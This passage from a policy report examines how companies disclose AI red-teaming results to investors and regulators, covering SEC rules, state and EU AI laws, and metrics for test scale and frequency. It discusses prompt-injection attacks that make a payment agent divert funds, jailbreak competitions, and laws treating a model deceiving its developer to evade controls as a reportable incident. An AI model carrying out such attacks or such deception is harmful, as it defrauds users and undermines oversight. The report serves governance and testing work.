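### What investors and insurers ask for

Shareholders of US companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, counts 18 proposals about AI by the end of June 2026, 13 of which went to a vote. They won 7.8% of the vote on average, down from 10.4% at a similar point in 2025. Their subjects included data centres, privacy, misinformation and jobs.

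Most AI proposals go to a few large technology companies. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The AI proposal with the most support in 2026, at 18.4%, was for Amazon to explain how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets. Neither Mishra nor Glass Lewis describes a proposal to disclose adversarial test results.

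The shareholder vote percentages understate support among outside investors, because founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. A proposal asking both companies to assess the risks of using outside data improperly in their AI won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. If the founders voted against it and everyone else voted, about a quarter of the other votes at each company were in favour. This proposal comes closest to addressing provenance, although it concerns the data that goes into the AI, not the tests.

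In late 2025, SEC staff stopped giving companies substantive guidance on which shareholder proposals they could leave out of their proxy materials. Amazon then sought to exclude seven proposals on various subjects, and none went to a vote. Mishra thinks the change also pushed shareholders towards private negotiations, which outsiders can't count.

Large funds may want information without wanting to tell the board what to do. Glass Lewis finds that investors expect more of directors on AI but are reluctant to overrule them. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI won only 3.7% of the vote. Mishra finds more support for proposals that address a specific risk or gap in information at one company. A request for a few test figures would be closer to that kind of proposal than a demand to reorganise the board, but no proposal in these votes has yet made such a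 request.

Partnership on AI consulted investors, as well as companies, academics and civil society groups, before drafting its recommendations. The draft is not any one fund's policy, but it gives a fair idea of the questions investors have. Some are about how AI could affect a company's revenue, liability, insurance costs and valuation, and what information would let investors compare the company with its competitors. Others are about who audits AI systems and how often, and these are similar to the questions about provenance and frequency in the proposal for standard test disclosure.

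Insurers have more immediate reasons to ask about test results, since they pay some of the losses. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced an optional clause for general liability policies that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms from generative AI (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports strong interest, but Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the clause, did not know how many insurers had adopted it.

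Despite the exclusion, cyber policies, professional liability policies for technology companies and policies for directors may still pay for some AI losses, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Older policies often covered AI without mentioning it. Fenwick, another law firm, observes that insurers now prefer to state whether they cover it, and that they more often exclude it. Each exclusion can increase the loss per success in the formula, because shareholders bear what the insurer no longer pays.

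According to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, insurers that still offer cover used to ask whether and how a company used AI. They now also ask which models it uses, how it chose them, and what checks ensure accurate results. Axa XL sells additional cover to companies that build their own generative AI, including for tampering with training data. None of these accounts mentions an insurer that requires a particular adversarial test or sets a maximum attack success rate. Such a requirement would give companies a direct financial reason to produce the figures.

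### Too small or too technical?

A sceptic can use much of this evidence to argue that test figures don't belong in investor reports. Larger companies' share prices barely moved after the companies reported cyber incidents. The median cyber incident costs about as much as a typical firm spends on IT security in a year, and $100,000 a month is negligible for Alphabet. Shareholders have not voted for AI proposals in large numbers, and none of those proposals included a request for attack success rates.

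Investors can also easily misread the figures, since a higher attack success rate may only mean that the company has hired better testers. Partnership on AI warns that unnecessary detail can hide the information that matters. A precise percentage might even mislead more people than a vague warning. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, which discusses risk sections that companies write with AI's help, suggests that experienced investors can check a polished text against other information, while less experienced ones are more likely to accept it without checking.

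The objection about size holds for many companies, including the shop with the voucher agent. It is much weaker for a company whose main product is an AI model, or for a small company with a single large customer. Median losses are also a poor guide when a few disasters cause most of the total loss.

Small price movements do not prove that investors would ignore better information. Strauss and colleagues point out that share prices can reflect only what the market already knows, so they can't reveal what companies have left out. Investors' muted reaction to news of cyber incidents also does not show what they would do with several years of comparable test results, which might let them distinguish careful companies from careless ones before an attack.

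Adversarial test results are hard to interpret, but investors cope with similar technical difficulty in other industries. Few people who own shares in a drug company can interpret a clinical trial, so they rely on analysts who can. Those analysts need to know how many patients took part and what the researchers measured. An analyst who saw an attack success rate rise from 2% to 20% would need the same kind of detail about the tests before deciding whether to sell.

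## What the law requires and where the figures can be published

No SEC rule specifically requires a company to disclose its attack success rate. General disclosure rules may still require a listed company to report what its tests found, and newer AI laws require the largest developers to publish summaries of some tests and send others to officials. One test result can fall under several of these rules, so a company has to check each one.

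### Risk factors and management's discussion

Regulation S-K lists most of what the SEC requires in a 10-K. Under Item 105, a company must discuss the material risk factors that make its shares speculative or risky and explain how each one affects it. The SEC discourages warnings that any company could give, so the company that sells the payment agent should write about manipulated invoices instead of "evolving AI risks". Item 105 doesn't require it to report how often such invoices succeed in tests.

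Item 303, on management's discussion, is more likely to lead companies to disclose test results. Managers must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results or finances. Suppose an update raises the success rate of attacks on the payment agent from 2% to 20%, and the company expects to lose a large customer or postpone its next release. If the cost would be material, managers must describe the problem, and they could hardly do so honestly without mentioning the tests. If the engineers fix the weakness in a week, the company probably has nothing to report.

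A company that publishes a figure should follow the SEC's January 2020 guidance on performance metrics. The guidance calls for a clear definition of the metric, an explanation of how the company calculates it and the reasons it is useful to investors. If the company changes the method, for example from counting attempts to counting goals, it should consider whether to disclose the change, the reasons for it and the effect on the figures.

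A company takes less legal risk by saying nothing about its tests than by describing them incompletely. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that shareholders can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the company left out. A company that never mentions its tests therefore has little risk of such a suit, but the risk is much higher if it praises its "rigorous red teaming" and omits the 20% success rate.

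The rules are stricter for an S-1 registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the statement omits a material fact that the SEC's rules required, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

### When "could" becomes misleading

Most company risk factors describe what "could" or "may" happen. That wording becomes a problem once the company knows the event has happened. The most relevant decision is In re Alphabet (2021), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

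In March 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+, to outside developers for about three years. Google fixed the bug, but according to the shareholders' complaint, its executives decided not to tell the public after a memo from legal and policy staff warned that regulators would take an interest. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which warned that privacy and security problems could harm the business, had not materially changed.

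The court let the shareholders' claims over the two reports go ahead. It held that describing risks only as future possibilities can mislead investors if the company doesn't alert them that some may already have materialised. Alphabet pointed out that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports, but the court said the fix did not remove the consequences of three years of exposure for a business built on users' trust. The court was deciding only whether the complaint was strong enough to continue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

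Other courts have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reasoned that risk warnings concern the future and are unlikely to mislead anyone about the present. In 2023, however, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Facebook over warnings that data might be misused, when misuse had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear that case but dismissed it in November 2024 without settling the disagreement.

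The SEC has also penalised companies for such wording. In October 2024 Unisys, an IT company, agreed to pay $4 million after describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. Both now support the SEC's plans to reduce disclosure, so the agency may be less willing to bring another such case.

None of these cases involved an adversarial test of an AI system, and the analogy is imperfect because a test attack harms nobody. Whether a warning is misleading depends largely on whether it describes the weakness or the harm. "Our agents could be vulnerable to prompt injection" is misleading if the company's tests have shown that they are vulnerable and the weakness is material. "Thieves could use prompt injection to divert payments" remains true until a thief does so, but a company that knows the attack works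 one time in five would be unwise to rely on that wording.

A weakness that testers found in a prototype and engineers fixed before release hardly affects either sentence. If the weakness was in the live product for a year, the Alphabet decision suggests that fixing it may not be enough. A company can avoid most of this problem by writing that its tests have found such weaknesses and will probably find more.

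### The cybersecurity rule

One part of the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to describe in their annual 10-K how they assess and manage material cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors, and how their board and managers oversee the work. A company could include a paragraph on the scale and frequency of its adversarial testing. But Item 106 covers processes, so the company can comply without giving any results.

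The second part, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the response, and the US Attorney General can delay publication for reasons of national security or public safety.

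A successful test attack does not trigger Item 1.05, because the SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on a company's information systems and the testers have permission. Real attacks on AI don't always qualify either. The definition probably covers a prompt injection that makes the payment agent send customers' bank details to a stranger. It may not cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, because the user hasn't necessarily broken into the company's systems or taken its data. The company might then have to decide whether to report the event under the form's catch-all item.

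In April 2026 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to repeal both parts of the existing rule or narrow them considerably, according to LexBlog. They objected that Item 106 singles out one risk for a prescriptive section of its own. An earlier petition also sought to end the 8-K requirement (SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists a simpler Item 106 among Uyeda's suggestions.

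### What the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC spent much of 2026 proposing to reduce what companies must disclose. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), published in May, would let most listed companies leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, as the smallest ones already can. Of these proposals, it would have the largest consequences for AI developers, although it is not about AI.

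Only "large accelerated filers" would still have to include them. A company would be in this group if outside investors held at least $2 billion of its shares and it had been a reporting company for at least five years. The SEC estimates that 19.2% of companies would qualify, down from 35.4% now. The $2 billion threshold would still cover about 93.5% of the market by value, and the SEC argues that investors would lose little.

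That argument is weak for new AI companies. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) that newly public companies would have a five-year phase-in regardless of size. Even Anthropic could therefore omit risk factors from its annual reports until about 2031. Alphabet and Meta, which depend far less on selling AI models, would have to keep theirs.

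Anthropic might include risk factors anyway. Gibson Dunn notes that many small companies with the exemption still publish them because they can help in litigation. Managers would still have to discuss the company's results, though for two years instead of three, and Gibson Dunn's list of exemptions doesn't include the annual cybersecurity description. If the SEC adopts the plan, these two sections would be more dependable places to look for test results than the risk factors.

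SEC Chairman Paul Atkins also wants companies that keep risk factors to shorten them. In a speech on 17 February 2026, he complained that companies "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). He suggested a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability for some omissions. According to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), he left its boundaries open, and it could reshape both SEC enforcement and private lawsuits.

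A narrow safe harbour might help readers by removing warnings that apply to every company, but a broad one could protect a company that knew of a serious weakness and said nothing. That would weaken the incentive to disclose created by the Alphabet decision. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

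In September, the law firm Hunton wrote in *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* that it expected another SEC proposal, which might cover both risk factors and cybersecurity. It also expected the SEC to try to repeal the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which would remove one way for investors to request test figures. The proposal the SEC released on 13 November dealt with executive pay. In *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), Morrison Foerster reminds companies that many of the SEC's recent proposals are not yet final.

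The plan for half-yearly reports has met the most resistance. As of 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed it, according to a tracker by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The proposed half-yearly form, Form 10-S, would still cover material changes to risk factors and include the two officers' certifications, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.

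### Whether AI needs its own disclosure rule

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. According to Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how, if at all, the board oversees it, and report its material effects on their operations and consumers. The committee wanted to fit these topics into existing items of Regulation S-K and give companies up to a year to prepare.

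Atkins replied that the SEC should "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for each new thing that affects a business. In his view, rules based on materiality already cover AI. Peirce doubted that companies in different industries should have to report in the same way. Crowell thought the SEC was unlikely to act on the recommendation.

Atkins can cite the routine warnings that followed the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance, but general rules have also done little to get companies to report AI incidents in their filings. The committee's recommendation would not have ensured that companies reported their tests, because a company could answer all three requests without mentioning one.

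Strauss and colleagues propose guidance on which AI incidents are material, a new 8-K item for reporting those incidents, and an annual 10-K section in which companies explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their systems. They also propose that companies track certain figures internally, including the rate of successful jailbreaks. If the rate differed from its usual level by a statistically significant amount, the company's lawyers would consider whether to file an 8-K.

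Of these proposals, this one comes closest to using an attack success rate in securities law. The rate would serve only as a warning, and the company would report the event if its effect on the business was material. Investors would see the rate itself only if the company chose to include it.

To support their case, Strauss and colleagues analysed 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of those they could classify were positive in tone, and most were about deals or financial results. They argue that the 2023 cybersecurity rule made incident reports more timely and comparable, and that an AI item could do the same. The SEC is unlikely to adopt a similar rule for AI while industry groups are asking it to abolish the cybersecurity rule.

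For now the SEC relies on enforcement. On 30 October 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and wanted investors to have accurate information about material risks. He said "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it, according to *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026). The immediate concern was a possible investment bubble, not model security.

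The SEC has little experience of bringing such cases against large companies. Bloomberg Government counted 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Three involved public companies, all of them small. Most of the 23 were about promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place.

### AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

AI laws require certain developers to assess their models whether or not investors care about the results, but these laws cover few companies and mainly the most severe risks.

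| Law or code | When it applies | What the developer reports about tests | Who receives it | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public; a state office receives summaries on internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
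| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From 1 January 2027 | A similar summary | The public | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Detailed evaluation results for each model | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may receive a summary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53's full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report containing the summary in the table. The law expressly allows the developer to put this information in a system card.

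Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve particular dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The voucher agent is far outside this definition, and so are most thefts through the payment agent. SB 53 also doesn't prescribe a metric or format, so two developers can publish test summaries that can't be compared.

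SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to release the reports under the state's public records law. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The SEC's incident rule also excludes what testers deliberately bring about.

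Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53. The main remaining differences are its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

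EU law imposes the clearest duty to carry out adversarial tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

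The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories normally give the AI Office a report on each model before release, including its evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the most complete account of a model's tests usually goes to officials.

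The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Investors would learn of an incident only if the company or someone else made it public.

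### Federal vetting and the White House Accord

The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements, which also give investors little public information. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for federal officials to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). Developers can decline to take part. Three months later, a group of advocates asked the President to publish the framework, which was still confidential (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

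On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Reuters reports a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls.

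The Accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Even so, if a company tells investors that it follows the Accord and then misses the deadline for hiring an auditor, the statement may be misleading under ordinary securities law. None of the published deadlines covers the release of the auditors' findings.

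Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
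- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

Evaluations under these bills would inform the government's decisions about a model. Investors might not see the results, but Congress could require the regulator or the company to publish them.

### What regulators can do with comparable figures

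Regulators often receive descriptions of tests. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, demanded information from seven chatbot developers on their testing, monitoring and safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government. Descriptions help officials understand a particular failure, but some regulatory work requires figures that are comparable across companies.

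A regulator can set a threshold for a figure. For example, it might let an agent pay invoices above $10,000 without human approval only if fewer than 0.1% of attacks in a specified test succeed. It could set a looser limit for an agent that can do less damage. Officials could enforce such limits more consistently than a rule that safeguards be "robust". The regulator would have to choose the attacks, or have someone other than the company choose them, so that a company close to the limit couldn't pick easy ones.

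Comparable figures also help a regulator decide which companies to inspect. A regulator that supervises 40 companies may have enough staff to visit only five. If all 40 describe their testing as extensive, those descriptions don't help it choose. With figures, it can look for high attack success rates, old tests and serious unrepaired weaknesses. It may also want to visit a company that reports no successful attacks in 50 attempts before one that reports a 1% success rate in 10,000, because 50 attempts are too few to rule out a higher rate.

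Officials can also spot a decline in robustness from one version of a product to the next. Suppose ten of 1,000 attacks succeeded on the old payment agent and 20 of 1,000 succeed on the new one. The rate has doubled, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 15 even if the two versions were equally robust. If the figures were 100 and 200 successes out of 10,000, the difference would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Either comparison requires testers to use the same attacks and the same effort on both versions.

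Regulators can also use the figures to check companies' other statements. SEC staff could compare the success rate in a system card with the description of the same product in the 10-K, and ask the company to explain any conflict. They could not do this with results that a company has given only to the AI Office in Brussels, unless the AI Office shared them.

### Choosing where to publish

It makes more sense for a company to publish its full results in a system card when it releases a model, and to repeat only the few material figures in its 10-K, using the same definitions. If it held every figure for the 10-K, many would describe models it had already replaced by the time it filed. If a later test reveals a weakness that is material to investors, the company can disclose it in an 8-K instead of waiting for its next regular report.

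Companies face legal risk for statements on their websites as well as in their filings. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge let the SEC proceed over a statement on the company's website that allegedly exaggerated its security. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, but a system card that overstates a model's robustness could lead to a similar one.

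A company should also be careful about giving figures to one large shareholder in a private meeting. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that deliberately shares material information with selected investors must publish it at the same time, unless those investors have agreed to keep it confidential. Reports that a company is legally required to send to officials don't raise this problem.

| Where to publish | Main readers | Liability | Speed |
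|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | Shareholders, analysts, SEC staff | High: two senior officers certify the report, and anti-fraud rules apply | Once a year, currently 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends |
| 8-K | Traders, analysts, journalists | High: anti-fraud rules apply, without the certifications required for a 10-K | Voluntary reports at any time; four business days for a cybersecurity incident judged material |
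| System card | Researchers, customers, journalists | Moderate: anti-fraud rules can apply if it misleads investors, and state law may apply as well | Usually on the day of a model's release |
| Statutory public report | The public, state officials | State penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California; anti-fraud rules can also apply | In California, no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model |
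| Confidential filing | Officials only | Fines or penalties from the authority concerned; little risk of shareholder suits, because investors never see it | Usually before release for EU model reports; from 24 hours to 15 days for incidents |

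## Reporting how the testing was done: scale, frequency and origin

An attack success rate means little unless the company also explains how it tested, but companies often disclose only that they red-team their products. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had roughly that much information when they graded 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. A company earned one point for red teaming by its own staff and another for red teaming by outsiders, regardless of how long the tests lasted.

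### What counts as an attempt

Published accounts of a test usually give the number of attempts to make the system fail, but testers disagree about where one attempt ends and the next begins.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants could read a model's response and revise their attack as often as they liked before submitting it for a verdict. They held 271,588 chats with the models but made only 67,634 submissions. The researchers counted every chat as an attempt. If they had counted only submissions, the test would have looked about a quarter as large and the success rate about four times as high.

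Even for this one competition, the reported number of attempts varies. The paper gives 272,000 in its summary and "240K+" in its introduction, while *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, gives "more than 250,000". These differences would mislead nobody, but a company that rounded so freely in a 10-K would make its figures hard to compare from year to year.

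Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted this competition and two larger ones on its Arena website, where people win money for breaking AI models.

| Competition | Length | Testers | Attempts | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 22 | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Three weeks; results published in March 2026 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 13 | Dziemian and colleagues |
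| Hazard Hunt | 16 to 27 November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million user messages | 26 | Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* |

Hazard Hunt had three times as many attempts as the 2025 challenge and 21 times as many as the competition with 464 testers. But its total counts messages, and one conversation can contain dozens of them. Without the number of conversations, readers can't tell how much bigger Hazard Hunt was.

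These totals also cover every model in the competition. In the data Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. If Anthropic cited the competition as evidence about Opus 4.5, the accurate figure would be about 12,000.

### A million variants or a hundred hours

Suppose the voucher agent's testers think of ten ways to get a bigger voucher, and software rewords each of them 100,000 times. The shop can report a million attempts, but if its filter recognises all ten ideas, every attempt will fail. Suppose five specialists then spend a total of 100 hours testing the same agent. They make 600 attempts using 60 different ideas, and these fail too.

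The million attempts are less convincing than they look, because the software tried only ten ideas. If the attempts were independent, a million failures would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about three attempts in a million succeed. But when *n* independent ideas all fail, the share of ideas that work could still, with the same confidence, be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% for ten ideas and 5% for 60. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the testers' ideas are a fair sample of what real attackers will think of.

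Counting ideas is difficult, though. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word counted as a new attack. They then used a language model to label the strategies in the submissions, which produced more than 150,000 labels. Software sorted the labels into nearly 1,000 groups, and the researchers condensed these into 27 strategies. A company could justify reporting either nearly 1,000 or 27 strategies for the same test. Some participants also used a single strategy repeatedly, and the researchers kept those attempts because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

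A count of attack goals is easier to check. A goal is an outcome the attacker wants, such as an invoice paid to the wrong account, and a company can list the goals before the test begins. The 2025 challenge had 44 scenarios, each with a stated goal and criteria for success. A count of goals can also mislead, since a company could split one theft into ten goals by changing the amount. A short public list of the types of goal would make such splitting obvious.

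Hours of skilled human work are harder to inflate with software. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months on a 2024 bounty, which offered money to anyone who could get past a new set of filters. A public demonstration of a later version of the filters, in February 2025, lasted about a week and drew 339 people, who spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. By number of chats, the demonstration was slightly larger than the competition with 464 testers, but no one can compare the effort because Dziemian and colleagues do not report hours.

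The value of an hour of testing depends on the tester's skill, and job titles are a poor guide to skill. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the most successful tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now take much more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, so fewer people are both able and willing to test the best models. It would make sense for a company to count a tester as an expert only if that person has found confirmed failures in similar systems before, and to publish whatever rule it uses.

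The number of testers is a weaker measure because a few people do most of the useful work. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those families each came from a single person. In Hazard Hunt, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model. A company that reports 500 testers should also report the share of attempts made by the ten most active.

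Prizes also affect the number of attempts. The 2025 challenge divided $171,800 in prizes partly by how many successful attacks each participant made, which gave participants a reason to repeat whatever worked. A company that pays only for new kinds of failure will probably record fewer attempts and learn more from them.

### Money and computing power

Spending on testing is easy to report but hard to compare. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for a competition that Gray Swan launched in October 2026. That is more than seven times the prize money in the competition with 464 testers. But prize money leaves out salaries, software and the cost of running the models, and a company can spend a lot on a mediocre test.

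Investors can learn more from a testing budget by comparing it with what an attacker could gain. The loss from one successful attack on the payment agent was $50,000. If the company spent $5,000 on testing the agent, a thief could spend ten times as much on attacking it and break even after one success.

For automated attacks, the equivalent of hours is the computing power used or, more simply, the number of attempts allowed at each goal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. That figure lets a reader distinguish this kind of testing from a test that stopped after five attempts. A company should also name the attacking software and its version, because a newer version may find more with the same number of attempts.

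### Products and languages

A company may test one product thoroughly and leave another untested, so investors need to know what share of customer use the testing covers. Suppose the company behind the payment agent sells four products and tests three of them. It can truthfully report 75% coverage, but if the fourth product handles 60% of all customer tasks, coverage by use is only 40%.

Companies should report coverage of whole products, including the tools they can use, the data they can reach and the filters around them. Majumdar and colleagues complain that testers concentrate on the underlying model and neglect the system that a company builds with it. The shop with the voucher agent probably buys its model from a large developer. Quoting the developer's test results would not show whether the shop's own checkout rejects a $50 voucher.

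They also note that most testing is in English. A company that says it "tested in 20 languages" may still have made 99% of its attempts in English. It could instead publish the share of attempts in each main language beside the share of customers who use that language. A gap between the two may be defensible if attacks in one language work equally well in another, but the company would have to test that.

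Two models on the same list may not have faced the same tests either. In early December 2026, Gray Swan listed 16 sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, though the two models' reports are dated one day apart. In the competition with 464 testers, three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so they faced 29 scenarios while the others faced 37. If a product wasn't put through part of a test, the company should say which part and why.

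### How often and how recently

A company can describe the frequency of its tests with a few simple figures:

- **Tests per release** is the number of test campaigns divided by the number of versions the company released. It shows whether testing keeps up with the product, but a company can improve it by counting small checks as campaigns or by calling a new version an update.
- **Retest share** is the percentage of significant changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards after which the company tested again. It depends on what the company considers significant.
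- **Age at filing** is the number of days between the last test and the date of the report. A low number is no comfort if the testers attacked a version that customers no longer use.

Some companies test on fixed dates and others test whenever the product changes. AIUC-1, a 2025 certification standard for AI agents, requires outsiders to test an agent's resistance to attack at least every three months. Updates under the EU's Code of Practice also come at a fixed interval, every six months. A fixed interval is easy to verify, and a manager under pressure can't argue that this quarter's changes were too small to need a test.

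However, testing on fixed dates can miss the most dangerous period. Suppose the payment agent passes its quarterly test on 10 December, and on 5 January the engineers let it change suppliers' bank details. When the company files its 10-K on 1 March, the last test is 81 days old, which is within the three-month limit, but nobody has tested the feature that a thief would try first.

Models now change much faster than once a quarter. Gray Swan's tracker lists five Google and OpenAI models with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. Gray Swan says it tests each new release on its benchmarks, so its testing schedule follows model changes. Developers of products that use these models need a similar schedule, because a supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour even when the company selling the agent has changed nothing.

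Testing only after changes leaves a different gap, because a product that stays the same for a year still faces new attacks. CAISI stresses that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt to particular targets and defences. A sensible policy is therefore to test after every significant change and at least once every quarter or half-year. The company should decide in advance which changes count as significant. A reasonable minimum would be a new model, a new tool or permission, and any change to a safeguard.

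In its 10-K, the company could write: "We made 12 significant changes to the payment agent this year and retested it after nine of them. The last test was on 10 December. We have since added one feature, which we have not tested." Most lawyers will dislike the last sentence, but an investor would learn more from it than from the others.

### Who tested, who chose them and who paid

Companies' own testers know the product well and can start before it is finished, but they may lack the knowledge to recognise some failures. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employee testers have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments, where companies consider them appropriate, can add expertise and independent methods to in-house work.

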